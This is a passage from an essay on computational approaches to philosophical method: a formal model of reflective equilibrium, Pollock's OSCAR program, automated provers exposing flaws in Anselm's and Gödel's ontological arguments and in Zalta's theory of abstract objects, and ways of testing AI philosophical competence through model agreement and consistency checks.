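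The person then alternates between two steps. She picks the highest-scoring theory for her current commitments, then the highest-scoring commitments for that theory. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

### Five people who may have lied

Beisbart and colleagues tried the model on seven unnamed sentences and eight arguments. We can read the sentences as claims about lying. Two of them are general principles. According to the belief principle, a statement is a lie exactly when the speaker believes it is false. According to the falsity principle, it is a lie exactly when it *is* false. The other five sentences say that particular people lied:

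- Ann said something false, and she knew it was false.
- Ben said something he believed was false, but it was true.
- Cara said something false that she believed.
- Dan said something he believed was false, and nobody can find out whether it was.
- Eve said something false, and nobody can find out what she believed.

The two principles have these consequences:

| Speaker | Belief principle | Falsity principle |
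|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lied | Lied |
| Ben | Lied | Did not lie |
| Cara | Did not lie | Lied |
| Dan | Lied | Leaves it open |
| Eve | Leaves it open | Lied |

Each principle also implies that the other is wrong.

Suppose a student starts out thinking that everyone except Cara lied, and has no view yet about the principles. If she adopts the belief principle as her whole theory, it fails to imply her judgement about Eve, which adds 1 to d. It also has two consequences she has not considered, that the belief principle is right and that the falsity principle is wrong, and these add 0.3 each. So d is 1.6, account is 1 − (1.6/7)² or about 0.948, and the total score is about 0.982. Adding "Eve lied" as a second principle lowers systematicity to 0.980 but raises account to 0.993. The total rises to 0.986, so she begins with this two-principle theory.

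Next she revises her commitments by accepting the belief principle and rejecting the falsity principle. Her commitments now match her theory exactly, and the score rises to 0.989.

When she reconsiders the theory, "Eve lied" is no longer worth keeping as a principle. Dropping it does less harm than it would have at the start, since everything else now fits, and the score rises to 0.993. Her theory no longer supports her judgement about Eve, so she gives that up too, which slightly reduces faithfulness but raises the score to 0.998. Neither step can improve on this, so she stops. Her final position seems sensible. She thinks that lying depends on what the speaker believes, and she has no view about Eve.

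Another of the paper's cases begins with a contradiction. The student accepts the falsity principle but also thinks that Ann, Ben and Dan lied, although what Ben said was true. The process makes her give up the falsity principle and keep all three judgements, because the belief principle explains them together.

In a third case, she begins by thinking that all five people lied. The process can end in either of two positions, both scoring about 0.992. In one, she adopts the belief principle, decides that Cara did not lie and drops her judgement about Eve. In the other, she adopts the falsity principle, decides that Ben did not lie and drops her judgement about Dan. A random choice between tied options determines which position she reaches.

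The best position also depends on the weights. In the first case, the top three each fall short in one respect, by the same amount before weighting. The student can give up her judgement about Eve, add it to her theory as an extra principle, or keep it without any support from the theory. The best of these is the one that falls short on the quantity with the smallest weight. Here that quantity is faithfulness, so she gives up the judgement. If it were systematicity, she would add the extra principle.

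Beisbart and colleagues found that small changes in the weights do not change the results in their four examples. They do not claim to know the right weights. They suggest that the method might include one fixed set, that the weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might choose her own. They admit that if people choose their own weights, the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary.

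They also think that much of the debate about reflective equilibrium has been premature. For example, critics have called the method too conservative because people who use it may never get far from their starting opinions. In the model, how far people move depends on the weight given to faithfulness to those opinions, so the objection applies to only some versions of the method. The model makes this clarification more precise than it could have been while "equilibrium" was a metaphor.

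### How often the process finds the best position

The score never falls from one step to the next, and there are only finitely many positions, so the process always ends. But it may end before the person reaches the best position, because getting there may require changing the theory and the commitments at the same time, and the person changes only one at a time.

Beisbart and colleagues tested this with two sets of 500 simulations. In the first set, they kept the seven sentences and the usual weights but drew the starting commitments at random. The process ended in a best position, one with the highest possible score, 95% of the time. In 75% of those cases, the position was also a *full equilibrium*, a best position in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. In the second set, they used the starting commitments from their four examples and varied the weights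 at random. The figures were 88% and 65%.

These tests all used one small set of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a much larger study with randomly generated arguments. They used pools of six to nine sentences plus their negations. For each pool size, they generated 50 sets of arguments and 20 sets of starting commitments. Combining these with 36 choices of weights and four versions of the model gave 576,000 set-ups (*Introduction*).

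One version was the original. In another they removed the squares from the formulas, since nobody had given a reason for squaring. They also made a version of each in which a person can change her mind about only one sentence per step, because real people do not compare every possible theory before choosing one. The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* contains the overall results:

| Version | End positions that are best positions | Best positions that the process reaches |
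|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% |
| Without squares | 73% | 33% |
| Original, one change per step | 33% | 27% |
| Without squares, one change per step | 45% | 14% |

The original did clearly worse here than in the 2021 simulations, perhaps partly because Freivogel and Cacean averaged over weights from the whole range. They found that the process tends to succeed more often when systematicity has a large weight and account a small one, and the 2021 examples tend to use such weights.

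The versions that change one sentence at a time are more realistic, but they generally did worse, especially with larger pools. This is a problem because the original cannot handle large pools. According to the *Summary*, a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each, so at every revision of their commitments they would have to compare 3^25 possibilities, or roughly 850 billion. The one encouraging exception Freivogel and Cacean found is the one-change version without squares, which reaches best positions about as reliably as the versions that search everything if systematicity outweighs account.

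The shape of the formulas also matters. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* proves that, in the versions without squares, every best position is a full equilibrium if account has more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness has more weight, a person in a best position never gives up any of her starting commitments. So if account has a weight of 0.34 and faithfulness 0.33, swapping the two weights turns someone who will give up any judgement that does not fit her theory into someone who keeps every judgement she began with. Good reasoning is unlikely to depend so heavily on a difference of one hundredth.

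Freivogel and Cacean concluded that no version was best in every respect and none was clearly inadequate. All four were satisfactory at producing consistent positions, though full equilibria were fairly rare. They also identified a flaw in the measure of systematicity, which gives a perfect score to any theory with a single principle, however little follows from it. "Ann lied" would count as a perfectly systematic theory of lying. They tested several replacements against six requirements, and the best met five.

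### Whether different starting points end together

Two people who use the same arguments and weights may still begin with different judgements. Later simulations of the original model examined 13,000 random sets of arguments, each with two random starting points. In 2,444 of these pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs, or about 27%.

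People who reached different positions still tended to move closer together. Only 7% of the pairs of starting positions were compatible, meaning that one person could accept everything in both without contradiction. Of the pairs of full equilibria they reached, 31% were compatible. A separate test on 30 sets of arguments simulated every possible starting point. Typically, about 870 starting points per set led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria.

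So the method cannot justify every belief a person might start with. However, in all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence in the pool belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. If one sentence had been "insects matter morally", one person could have reached a full equilibrium that included it and another person one that included its negation, and neither would have made a mistake by the model's standards.

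Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a whole community. They guaranteed that each member would reach an equilibrium and put many constraints on how the members deliberate, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Two models with different designs therefore suggest that people can follow the method of reflective equilibrium fully and still disagree with others who have done the same. This weakens the hope that an AI could use the method to decide which of two carefully worked out moral views to act on.

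Other people are now using the model for questions of their own. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse, 2023) used it to study whether citizens with very different moral outlooks could each be justified in accepting the same political principles, a question John Rawls left open. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) introduced a collection of papers on how to understand, formalise and apply the method. None of this shows that real philosophers reason as the model prescribes.

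### OSCAR and reasons that later evidence can defeat

Every argument in the reflective equilibrium model is deductively valid, unlike most everyday reasoning. If something looks red to you, you have a good reason to believe that it is red, but you might later learn something that makes the reason worthless. Philosophers call such reasons *defeasible*. In the 1980s, Pollock began working on a formal theory of them that he aimed to program, and his 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry* describes the theory behind OSCAR.

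The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. If an object looks red but the person who made it tells you that it is white, you have a rebutting defeater. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* gives Pollock's example, in which you learn that red lights are shining on the object and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. This gives you no reason to think the object isn't red, but its looking red no longer supports the belief that it is.

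Pollock wrote defeasible rules for perception, memory, generalising from samples, applying statistics to single cases, and assuming that things stay as they were. His program OSCAR combines these rules with ordinary deduction to build chains of argument, then computes which conclusions remain undefeated.

His treatment of the lottery paradox illustrates this. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the odds give you a strong defeasible reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose. You have an equally strong reason to believe the same about every other ticket, but accepting all million conclusions contradicts the fact that some ticket will win.

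OSCAR detects the conflict by combining the arguments. If tickets 2 to 1,000,000 all lose and one ticket wins, ticket 1 must win. This rebuts the argument that ticket 1 will lose, and the same reasoning rebuts the argument for every other ticket. Since the arguments are equally strong, OSCAR rejects them all. It can still conclude that ticket 1 will very probably lose, but not that it *will* lose.

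Some philosophers would object that it is reasonable to believe your lottery ticket will lose. They would instead deny that someone who is justified in believing each of a million claims is justified in believing that all of them are true. Pollock built his own answer into the program, so running it cannot show who is right.

#### What Pollock had to change

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, described cases that existing theories of defeasible reasoning, including his own earlier one, tended to get wrong, and proposed a repair. He then used the repaired theory to distinguish the lottery paradox from the similar paradox of the preface.

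Suppose a careful author believes each of the 300 claims in her book but, having made mistakes before, also believes that the book contains at least one error. These beliefs cannot all be true. If a program treated them like the beliefs in the lottery paradox, it would have to reject every claim in the book, which is absurd.

If each of the book's 300 claims independently has a 99% chance of being true, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is false. Using this against claim 17 requires assuming that the other 299 are true, but then the chance that the book contains an error is only 1%. The assumption undercuts the reason for expecting an error. The lottery is different because some ticket wins no matter how many of the others have lost.

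Pollock also found that the undercutting defeaters were often the hardest part of a rule to get right. For example, he argued that the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to infer what an event leaves unchanged, is easy to solve once you have the right undercutting defeaters for reasoning about causes, and he programmed this solution into OSCAR. A programmer has to state what counts as unusual, whereas a philosopher writing an essay can just say that a reason holds "unless something unusual is going on."

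Turing's result about provability means that, in any reasonably rich logic, no procedure can always finish checking that nothing defeats a conclusion. Pollock's project page, *John L. Pollock*, presents OSCAR's reasoner as the first in the world that could work in such a logic. OSCAR accepts conclusions provisionally and withdraws them if it later finds a defeater. In this respect it resembles the never-finished machine to which Dai compared philosophy. OSCAR shows that such a program can be exact and useful, but the rules for when to change its conclusions still come from Pollock.

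Newcomb's problem illustrates the dependence on those rules. Someone could give OSCAR the usual argument for each choice as a defeasible reason. If the reasons are equally strong, OSCAR will draw neither conclusion. A philosopher who favours taking both boxes would add an undercutting defeater, that a correlation is no reason to act unless the act causes the outcome. An opponent would leave this out. OSCAR would process either set of rules without error and give each philosopher the answer she already had.

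### The two programs and the six milestones

| Milestone | Reflective equilibrium model | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed clear cases | Partly, such as resolving a contradiction in favour of the better-connected judgements | Yes for simple cases such as the red light, but not for the lottery |
| Adequacy condition stated first | Only loose ones | No single formal one |
| Runs without steering | Only after someone supplies sentences, arguments and weights | Only after someone supplies premises, kinds of reason and their strengths |
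| Checkable result not put in | Yes, but about the method and not about any philosophical question | Partly, in the cases that forced a repair |
| Independent formulations coincide | No, since even removing the squares changes the results | Partly, but rival theories also shared mistakes |
| Prediction that could fail | Possible after someone picks the weights | Possible after someone fixes the reasons |

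Beisbart and colleagues required in advance that the model be faithful to the core idea of reflective equilibrium and that it be fruitful. But they judged faithfulness partly by whether the results looked plausible to them, so a model would have had to behave quite strangely to fail. Freivogel and Cacean used sharper measures, such as how often a position is consistent, but did not say beforehand what score would count as failure.

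OSCAR illustrates a risk with the fifth milestone. By 1994 there were several formal theories of defeasible reasoning, and Pollock thought they all tended to mishandle the same cases. If he was right, anyone who took their agreement on those cases as a sign of correctness would have been misled.

Researchers could test the model of reflective equilibrium on held-out cases fairly soon. Beisbart and colleagues point out that if people may choose their own weights, an observer could fit the weights to many real changes of mind. A good fit would be weak evidence for the model, because three adjustable weights can accommodate a lot. A stronger test would use a philosopher who has revised her views in print several times. Researchers would choose weights that match her early revisions, publish them, and then predict which judgements she gave up later. They would have to list the sentences and arguments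 without looking at the later work. If the predictions failed for most philosophers, the model might still be a good account of how people should reason, but it would be hard to defend as a description of how they actually reason.

### Sentences and arguments supplied by hand

The most serious objection to both programs is that people do much of the philosophy before the programs run. They decide which sentences matter, which arguments are valid and which considerations count as reasons. The objection applies a little less to OSCAR, which builds its own chains of argument from the premises it receives. But OSCAR can't come up with a new kind of reason, and neither program can invent a concept.

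The example about lying shows why this limitation matters. When the student began by thinking that all five people had lied, she had to give up two of her judgements, chosen at random. Yet a simple principle fits all five: a statement is a lie if it is false *or* the speaker believes it is false. If we add this principle to the pool, with the arguments that connect it to the five cases, she adopts it, keeps every judgement and reaches a perfect score of 1. It may not be a good definition of lying, since it turns honest mistakes into lies. But any competent student who held those five judgements would think of it within a minute, and the model has no way to generate it if it isn't already in the pool.

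In terms of Dai's three-part model, both programs mostly cover evaluating. The reflective equilibrium model revises the student's opinions but not her standards for a good theory, because the weights stay fixed. It also cannot propose anything new.

Beisbart and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed pool and offer their model only as a proof of concept, to show that reflective equilibrium can be spelled out precisely and consistently. The objection does not affect that claim. They also argue that most of the model's simplifications could be removed. Background theories, such as a psychological account of why people lie, could enter through the list of arguments. Some commitments could carry more weight than others. The arguments could also be reinterpreted to include inductive ones, which would bring the model closer to OSCAR.

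The model counts principles without considering their content, so it cannot distinguish a natural principle from a contrived one. Their answer to this worry is less satisfying. They suggest keeping overly complicated principles and predicates like "grue" out of the pool. That would work, but somebody would have to identify the bad predicates in advance, which is the same task that users of Carnap's rule had to do themselves.

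Letting the program add sentences as it goes would not be enough, because the score depends on the pool being limited. If the student who thinks that everyone except Cara lied could add any sentence, she could add "Ann, Ben, Dan and Eve lied, and Cara did not" and adopt it as her only principle. It would earn a perfect score, because it is a single principle that implies all her judgements and she has given nothing up, yet it explains nothing. Beisbart and colleagues mention in a note that a pool need not contain such combined sentences. An open pool would contain them, so an extended model would need a measure of simplicity that takes account of a principle's content.

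The length of a principle is one candidate measure, as in Solomonoff induction. It would rule out the long list of names. But Goodman's point about "grue" applies, since someone could always replace the list with a single new word that means "Ann, Ben, Dan or Eve". The measure would have to give a larger penalty to new words that are less useful elsewhere, so that a word invented for four people is penalized much more than "belief", which people need to explain thousands of other things. No one has shown how to do this to the satisfaction of both sides of a real philosophical dispute.

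The extended model would also need a source of new sentences. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes a procedure that allows sentences to be added along the way. A philosopher translates an argument into formal logic using an interactive proof assistant, a program that checks each step, and adds postulates about what the terms mean. The computer helps her check whether the resulting argument is valid, consistent and free of circularity. She then revises the translation or the postulates and tries again. The postulates change throughout, as they do in real philosophy, but the philosopher still has to come up with them.

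To answer the objection, a program would have to make the proposals itself. It could use a language model to suggest principles, counterexamples and distinctions, a proof checker to test the arguments that connect them, and something like the score to choose which suggestions to keep. Researchers could test the program on a debate that began after the language model's training data ends, so that it could not repeat what philosophers had written. They would give it the sentences and arguments from an early stage of the debate and see whether it added a sentence that changed which theory scored best. The stopped-clock case would do this if the theory that knowledge is justified true belief had been ahead. Philosophers on both sides would then have to agree that the new sentence was relevant, without being told where it came from.

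## What automated provers have found in philosophical arguments

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given statement from given assumptions. It can't suggest a new principle or judge whether an old one is plausible, so it does even less of a philosopher's work than the model of reflective equilibrium or OSCAR. But provers and related software have helped people find things that experts had overlooked. Dai's critics asked him to show something useful that the study of philosophical method has produced, and these findings are the best candidates. The three best-documented cases come from metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like in general.

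### Anselm's argument with fewer premises

Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God is a being so great that we can conceive of nothing greater. Such a being has to exist in reality, he thought, because otherwise we could conceive of something greater. In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta wrote out this argument in formal logic. If we call a conceivable thing *supreme* when nothing conceivable is greater, their version has three premises:

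- There is a supreme thing.
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- If the supreme thing does not exist in reality, then something conceivable is greater than it.

Here, "there is" doesn't imply existence in reality, so the first premise does not simply assume the conclusion. The second premise ensures that there is only one supreme thing, which justifies the phrase "the supreme thing".

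Twenty years later they gave the argument to Prover9. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that the third premise is enough by itself. Suppose that the supreme thing does not exist in reality. By the third premise, something conceivable is greater than it. But nothing can be greater than the supreme thing unless there is a supreme thing, just as nobody can be taller than the present king of France. And if there is one, then by definition nothing conceivable is greater, so the supposition leads to a contradiction.

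This short argument is valid, but Oppenheimer and Zalta doubted that it proves anything. As Vestrucci explains in *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence* (2022), they saw that the reasoning is circular unless the third premise has independent support. The premise is logically equivalent to the conclusion. The short argument derives the conclusion from the premise. Conversely, if the supreme thing does exist, the "if" part of the premise is false, and standard logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true. A doubter who notices this equivalence has no reason to grant the premise.

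Paweł Garbacz argued in 2012 that the simplification resulted from how Oppenheimer and Zalta had translated their argument for Prover9. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), Oppenheimer and Zalta agreed that the translation was faulty and credited Garbacz with noticing some of the faults. Prover9's language has no equivalent of "the supreme thing", so they had to express such phrases in other ways, and they used one formula for two different claims. They also introduced a name for God with the assumption that God is the supreme thing. Because Prover9 treats every name as the name of something, this assumption already implied that there is a supreme thing. With a better translation, Prover9 needed all three premises.

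The short argument survives because Oppenheimer and Zalta wrote it themselves, in their original notation, after studying Prover9's output. The output had led them to notice that a simple statement about "the so-and-so" can be true only if there is a so-and-so. Another critic thought a believer could still defend the short argument, but objected that we may be able to conceive of an impossible being. The critic concluded that a proof from fewer premises is sometimes a worse argument.

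In *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022), Oppenheimer and Zalta answered several critics and defended a more refined version of the argument. According to Vestrucci, by 2021 they had reworded the third premise to state that if anything supreme does not exist in reality, then something conceivable is greater than it. People who think nothing is supreme can accept this premise, so the argument again needs the other two.

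Vestrucci thinks it took Prover9 to expose the problem with the original third premise. That is probably too strong, since the short argument takes only a few lines and a person could have found it. However, its authors had not found it in the twenty years before they ran the program.

### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

Gödel left a 1970 manuscript with an argument for God's existence. He called certain properties "positive" and defined a God-like being as one that has all of them. The logician Dana Scott transcribed the notes and added a clause to one definition. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo later encoded the argument for LEO-II, a prover that can handle statements about properties as well as things. In 2016 they reported that LEO-II had derived a contradiction from Gödel's own axioms, though not from Scott's version. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner,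 Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) says that philosophers had missed the contradiction.

One property *entails* another if, necessarily, everything that has the first also has the second. Gödel defined an *essence* of a thing as a property that entails every property the thing has. He did not require the thing to have its own essence, and this is the clause that Scott added. A thing *exists necessarily* if, for each of its essences, there has to be something that has that essence. The contradiction needs only these definitions and three of Gödel's axioms:

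- Necessary existence is positive.
- Whatever a positive property entails is also positive.
- A property and its negation are never both positive.

The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. Take the property of not being identical to oneself. Nothing could have it, so it entails every property, because there could never be a counterexample.
2. It therefore entails every property that Socrates has, which makes it an essence of Socrates by Gödel's definition. The same is true of everything else.
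3. If Socrates existed necessarily, something would have to have this essence, so something would have to differ from itself. That is impossible, so Socrates cannot exist necessarily, and neither can anything else.
4. Necessary existence is therefore also a property that nothing could have, so it too entails every property.
5. Necessary existence is positive by the first axiom, so every property is positive by the second. That includes being identical to oneself and not being identical to oneself.
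6. The third axiom rules this out.

Scott's clause stops the argument at step 2. Socrates is identical to himself, so a property that he lacks can't be his essence.

Steps 3 and 4 assume that from every situation, some situation is possible. The weakest standard logic of necessity drops this assumption and allows situations from which nothing is possible. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller 2026) shows that the axioms are still inconsistent in this logic. In a situation from which nothing is possible, everything counts as necessary because there are no possible counterexamples. Every property then entails every other and is positive, which again violates the third axiom.

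LEO-II found the contradiction without guidance, after people had chosen the logic and encoded the axioms. The hard part of the search was coming up with the strange property in step 1. Provers usually find such properties by matching formulas against each other, but LEO-II tried this one out, which Kirchner and colleagues call "blind-guessing". People then worked out an explanation that others could follow.

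Scott's version has a different problem, which is that its axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already found this, and a prover quickly confirmed it. According to the axioms, a God-like being exists necessarily, and being God-like is its essence. If it is raining, the God-like being has the property of existing while it rains. Its essence entails all its properties, including this one, so there could not be a God-like being without rain. But there has to be a God-like being, so it has to rain. The same reasoning works for any other truth.

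Several philosophers have weakened the axioms to avoid this result, and Kirchner and colleagues report that software confirmed the success of two of these attempts. One of them, by C. Anthony Anderson, allows more than one God-like being. A program can derive that consequence, but people have to decide whether it is an acceptable tradeoff.

### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

Since the 1980s Zalta has been developing a theory of abstract objects, such as numbers and fictional characters. It distinguishes two ways of having a property. Sherlock Holmes *encodes* being a detective, because the stories describe him as one, but he does not *exemplify* it the way a real detective does. He does exemplify being a fictional character. The theory's main axiom is that, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

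Romane Clark described a paradox in 1978 that threatens any theory of this kind. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify. Holmes has K, for example. By the axiom, there is an object that encodes K and nothing else. If this object exemplifies K, it encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so the object does not exemplify K. But if it does not exemplify K, it encodes a property it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K.

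Zalta knew about the paradox and blocked it with a grammatical rule against defining a property with a phrase about encoding. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta found a gap in this rule while Kirchner was implementing the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, as they describe in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (2017).

Kirchner wanted his encoding to satisfy the ordinary principle that a thing has the property of being so-and-so exactly when it is so-and-so. He could not verify this for some properties whose definitions contained a phrase beginning with "the". Using Isabelle, the team showed that the principle can fail for such properties in the kind of model he had based the encoding on. They then added the principle as an assumption and derived a contradiction.

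The grammatical rule did not apply inside phrases beginning with "the", so it allowed the property of being an x such that *the thing that is x and encodes a property it does not exemplify* is either red or not red. Everything is either red or not red, so x has this property exactly when there is such a thing, and there is such a thing exactly when x has K. The longer description therefore reintroduced K, the property Zalta had banned.

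The team repaired the theory by changing what such phrases mean. Definitions may now mention encoding, but some of them pick out no property, just as "the present king of France" picks out no person. Kirchner and colleagues say that the repair preserves all the important theorems, and that the problem had been overlooked, although it was in the October 2016 version of Zalta's own monograph.

The encoding also led to a new theorem. Zalta had shown that there must be at least six different properties. In the smallest model, a property is determined by whether each of two basic objects has it in each of two possible worlds. That makes four yes-or-no choices, so there are 2⁴, or 16, properties. This led the team to suspect that the theory itself implies at least 16 properties, and they then proved it without relying on the model, as Kirchner and colleagues describe.

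### Proofs written with a language model

In a 2025 study, Benzmüller and Scott formalised Gödel's manuscript as closely as they could and repaired its axioms in two ways. Benzmüller has since translated all thirty files of that study into Lean 4, another proof assistant. He produced the translation, including the proofs, interactively with Claude, Anthropic's language model.

Benzmüller did not have to trust Claude, because a program compared 548 statements in the two versions and found that they differed only in notation, and Lean then checked every proof. Lean would have rejected a bad proof, however convincing it looked. Dai hopes for a similar safeguard against persuasive philosophical arguments, but Lean checks only the steps from premises to conclusions.

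The new version also proves five statements that automated provers had reported proving but Isabelle could not confirm. One is that a God-like being is possible, which one of the repaired versions in the earlier files needed as an assumption. The proof uses only two axioms. The first is that a property and its negation are never both positive. The second, based on a footnote of Gödel's, is that for any collection of positive properties, having all of them is also positive.

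This second axiom applies to some collections that people would not normally think of. Applying it to all positive properties shows that being God-like is positive. Applying it to an empty collection shows that a property everything has is positive, since everything trivially has all of no properties. Applying it to a collection that contains only God-likeness shows that any property that necessarily belongs to the same things as God-likeness is positive. Now suppose that a God-like being is impossible. Then a property that nothing could have belongs to the same things as God-likeness, namely none, so it is positive. But its negation, the property that everything has, is also positive, which the other axiom forbids.

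Benzmüller remarks that this is arguably more than Gödel meant the footnote to imply, and that the derivation fails if the axiom excludes empty collections. He does not present the paper as a new philosophical analysis, but it gives defenders of Gödel's argument a reason to reconsider how to state this axiom.

Provers are already quite good at finding proofs of this kind. Benzmüller turned the arguments into 294 theorems and gave six provers at most a minute for each attempt. Between them, the provers found proofs of 232, or 79%.

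### Checking an argument and judging its premises

A prover can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but it can't show that the premises are true. A computer can instantly check that "Anything that can suffer matters morally, insects can suffer, so insects matter morally" is a valid argument, but all the philosophical difficulty is in the premises. Someone who is sure that insects don't matter morally can use the same valid argument to conclude that one of its premises is false.

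A proof of inconsistency is more useful because it gives everyone a reason to change something, though it does not settle what to change. Scott changed Gödel's definition of essence, but someone else could have rejected the axiom that necessary existence is positive. Scott's choice seems better because we expect a thing to have its own essence, but that judgement rests on what "essence" means, not on LEO-II's proof.

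People also have to judge whether a formal version is faithful to the original argument. In 2011, Prover9 correctly processed the formulas it received, but those formulas did not express the argument Oppenheimer and Zalta had in mind. They had made a mistake translating from one formal language to another, which ought to be easier than translating Anselm's Latin. Benzmüller's comparison of 548 statements guards against such errors, but this kind of comparison requires both versions to be formal, so it cannot check a formula against ordinary prose.

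Gödel's manuscript and Zalta's theory were already written in logical symbols, so they needed less interpretation than most philosophical arguments do. To encode an argument about whether an AI's advice is manipulative, for example, someone would first have to decide what counts as manipulation, which is what people disagree about.

These results most clearly meet one of the six milestones, which is to produce a checkable result that nobody put in. Anyone can verify the contradiction in Gödel's axioms without accepting a theory of philosophy. Valid proof also has agreed clear cases, and logicians set the standard for it long before anyone ran these programs. The provers need no human guidance once someone has supplied the axioms, although Kirchner's discovery took human judgement at nearly every stage. Isabelle and Lean give the same results for Gödel's argument, but they use the same encoding,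 so this is weak evidence of independent agreement. None of the work yields predictions about held-out cases.

The results are small-scale progress in philosophy. People who study Gödel's argument now know that they can't defend it as he wrote it, and Zalta has a better theory. It is less clear that the results are progress in the theory of philosophical reasoning. Dai would count an explicit method for some philosophical questions as metaphilosophical work, and provers do supply a method for finding out what follows from a set of premises. But logicians already had the theory behind that method. Dai also defines philosophical questions as those that lack an established method, so whether a set of axioms is consistent was hardly a philosophical question.

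These results support Dai's view that people are bad at recognising faulty philosophy, even in its most exact parts. Specialists overlooked a contradiction that takes six short steps to explain, and Zalta missed a paradox that he had tried to exclude. But Leahy could cite the same results, because they all came from the one part of philosophy where a computer can immediately detect people's mistakes.

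## Whether philosophical competence can be tested without known answers

A prover can show at once whether a formal argument is valid. Leahy's complaint about feedback concerns the rest of philosophy, where no program can check the answers. If nobody knows the right answer to a question, it is hard to see how anyone could tell which people or machines are good at answering it. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis blames the lack of exact definitions, and thinks such definitions would give people clear guidelines for judging whether a piece of philosophy had succeeded.

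One commenter told Dai that this is less of a problem than it seems, because people should easily notice if their AIs are bad at philosophy. The commenter said that nobody would employ AIs as mathematicians while believing they were bad at mathematics, or voluntarily hand them power while believing they were incompetent at philosophy. Dai answered that developers will optimise AIs for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive arguments. An employer can catch a bad mathematician by having someone check the proofs, so the commenter's reassurance depends on finding a comparable check for philosophy. People have proposed or tried several such checks.

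### Agreement between models

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* wanted to check models of philosophical reasoning against each other and against human reasoning. Each model would only have to rate the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous, since the commenter did not expect the models to give identical answers. People could then do whatever most of the models rated as good. The commenter expected this to work fairly early on, but called that optimism "not well justified and possibly motivated".

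Agreement is strong evidence when the judges are independent. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 70% chance of being right. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³). When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

Now suppose that half the time they do not think for themselves and simply share one judge's answer. In those cases they always agree, and they are right only 70% of the time. The chance that a unanimous answer is right falls to

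(0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.76

Adding more judges of this kind makes unanimity even weaker evidence that they are right. Ten independent judges would all agree only about 3% of the time, so if ten judges who copy half the time are unanimous, they have almost certainly copied. The chance that they are right is then about 71%, barely higher than for a single judge.

Using independent models doesn't protect against the failure that worried Dai, in which every model gets a whole class of untested problems wrong. If three independent judges each have only a 40% chance of being right about some unfamiliar kind of problem, then when they all agree, they are right only 23% of the time. Their agreement would make people more confident in the answer when it should make them less confident. Comparing the models with held-out human reasoning wouldn't reveal the mistake if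 humans have the same weakness.

Today's language models illustrate the problem of copying. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an essay from June 2025, reports that every model its author tried would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, although philosophers are divided on it. A commenter on the essay pointed out that some of the models called the predictor "Omega" and framed the choice as one between causal and evidential decision theory. The commenter doubted that most philosophers would use that name, and took the wording as fairly good evidence that the models had learned their answer partly from LessWrong, a discussion site where the problem is popular. If so, agreement among many models may be little more evidence than one model's answer.

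Developers could test how much of models' agreement about Newcomb's problem comes from shared training text by training several models on text with all discussion of the problem removed. If those models still agreed, their agreement would be much stronger evidence of philosophical competence. The test would be expensive, and related ideas would probably remain in the text.

A model's answers can also contradict each other, which is much easier to test. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions where people have little evidence and no practical way to verify an answer, and so have to rely on argument. In one of the tests, ACCoRD, researchers put related questions to separate instances of the same model and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, one instance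 might give a 30% probability that insects can suffer, while another gives a 40% probability that insects can suffer *and* that people ought to protect them. These answers are inconsistent because two claims together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

Models generated nearly 14,000 of these consistency conditions, of 18 types, and the researchers checked and approved 567 for the index. The test needs no answer key, because the two answers above cannot both be reasonable, whatever the truth about insects. Cooper and colleagues say that people cannot by default trust a model's reasoning on a set of questions it answers inconsistently. A perfect score means little on its own, because a model certain that humans are the only animals that can suffer could answer every question about animal suffering consistently.

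### Methods that succeed on questions with known answers

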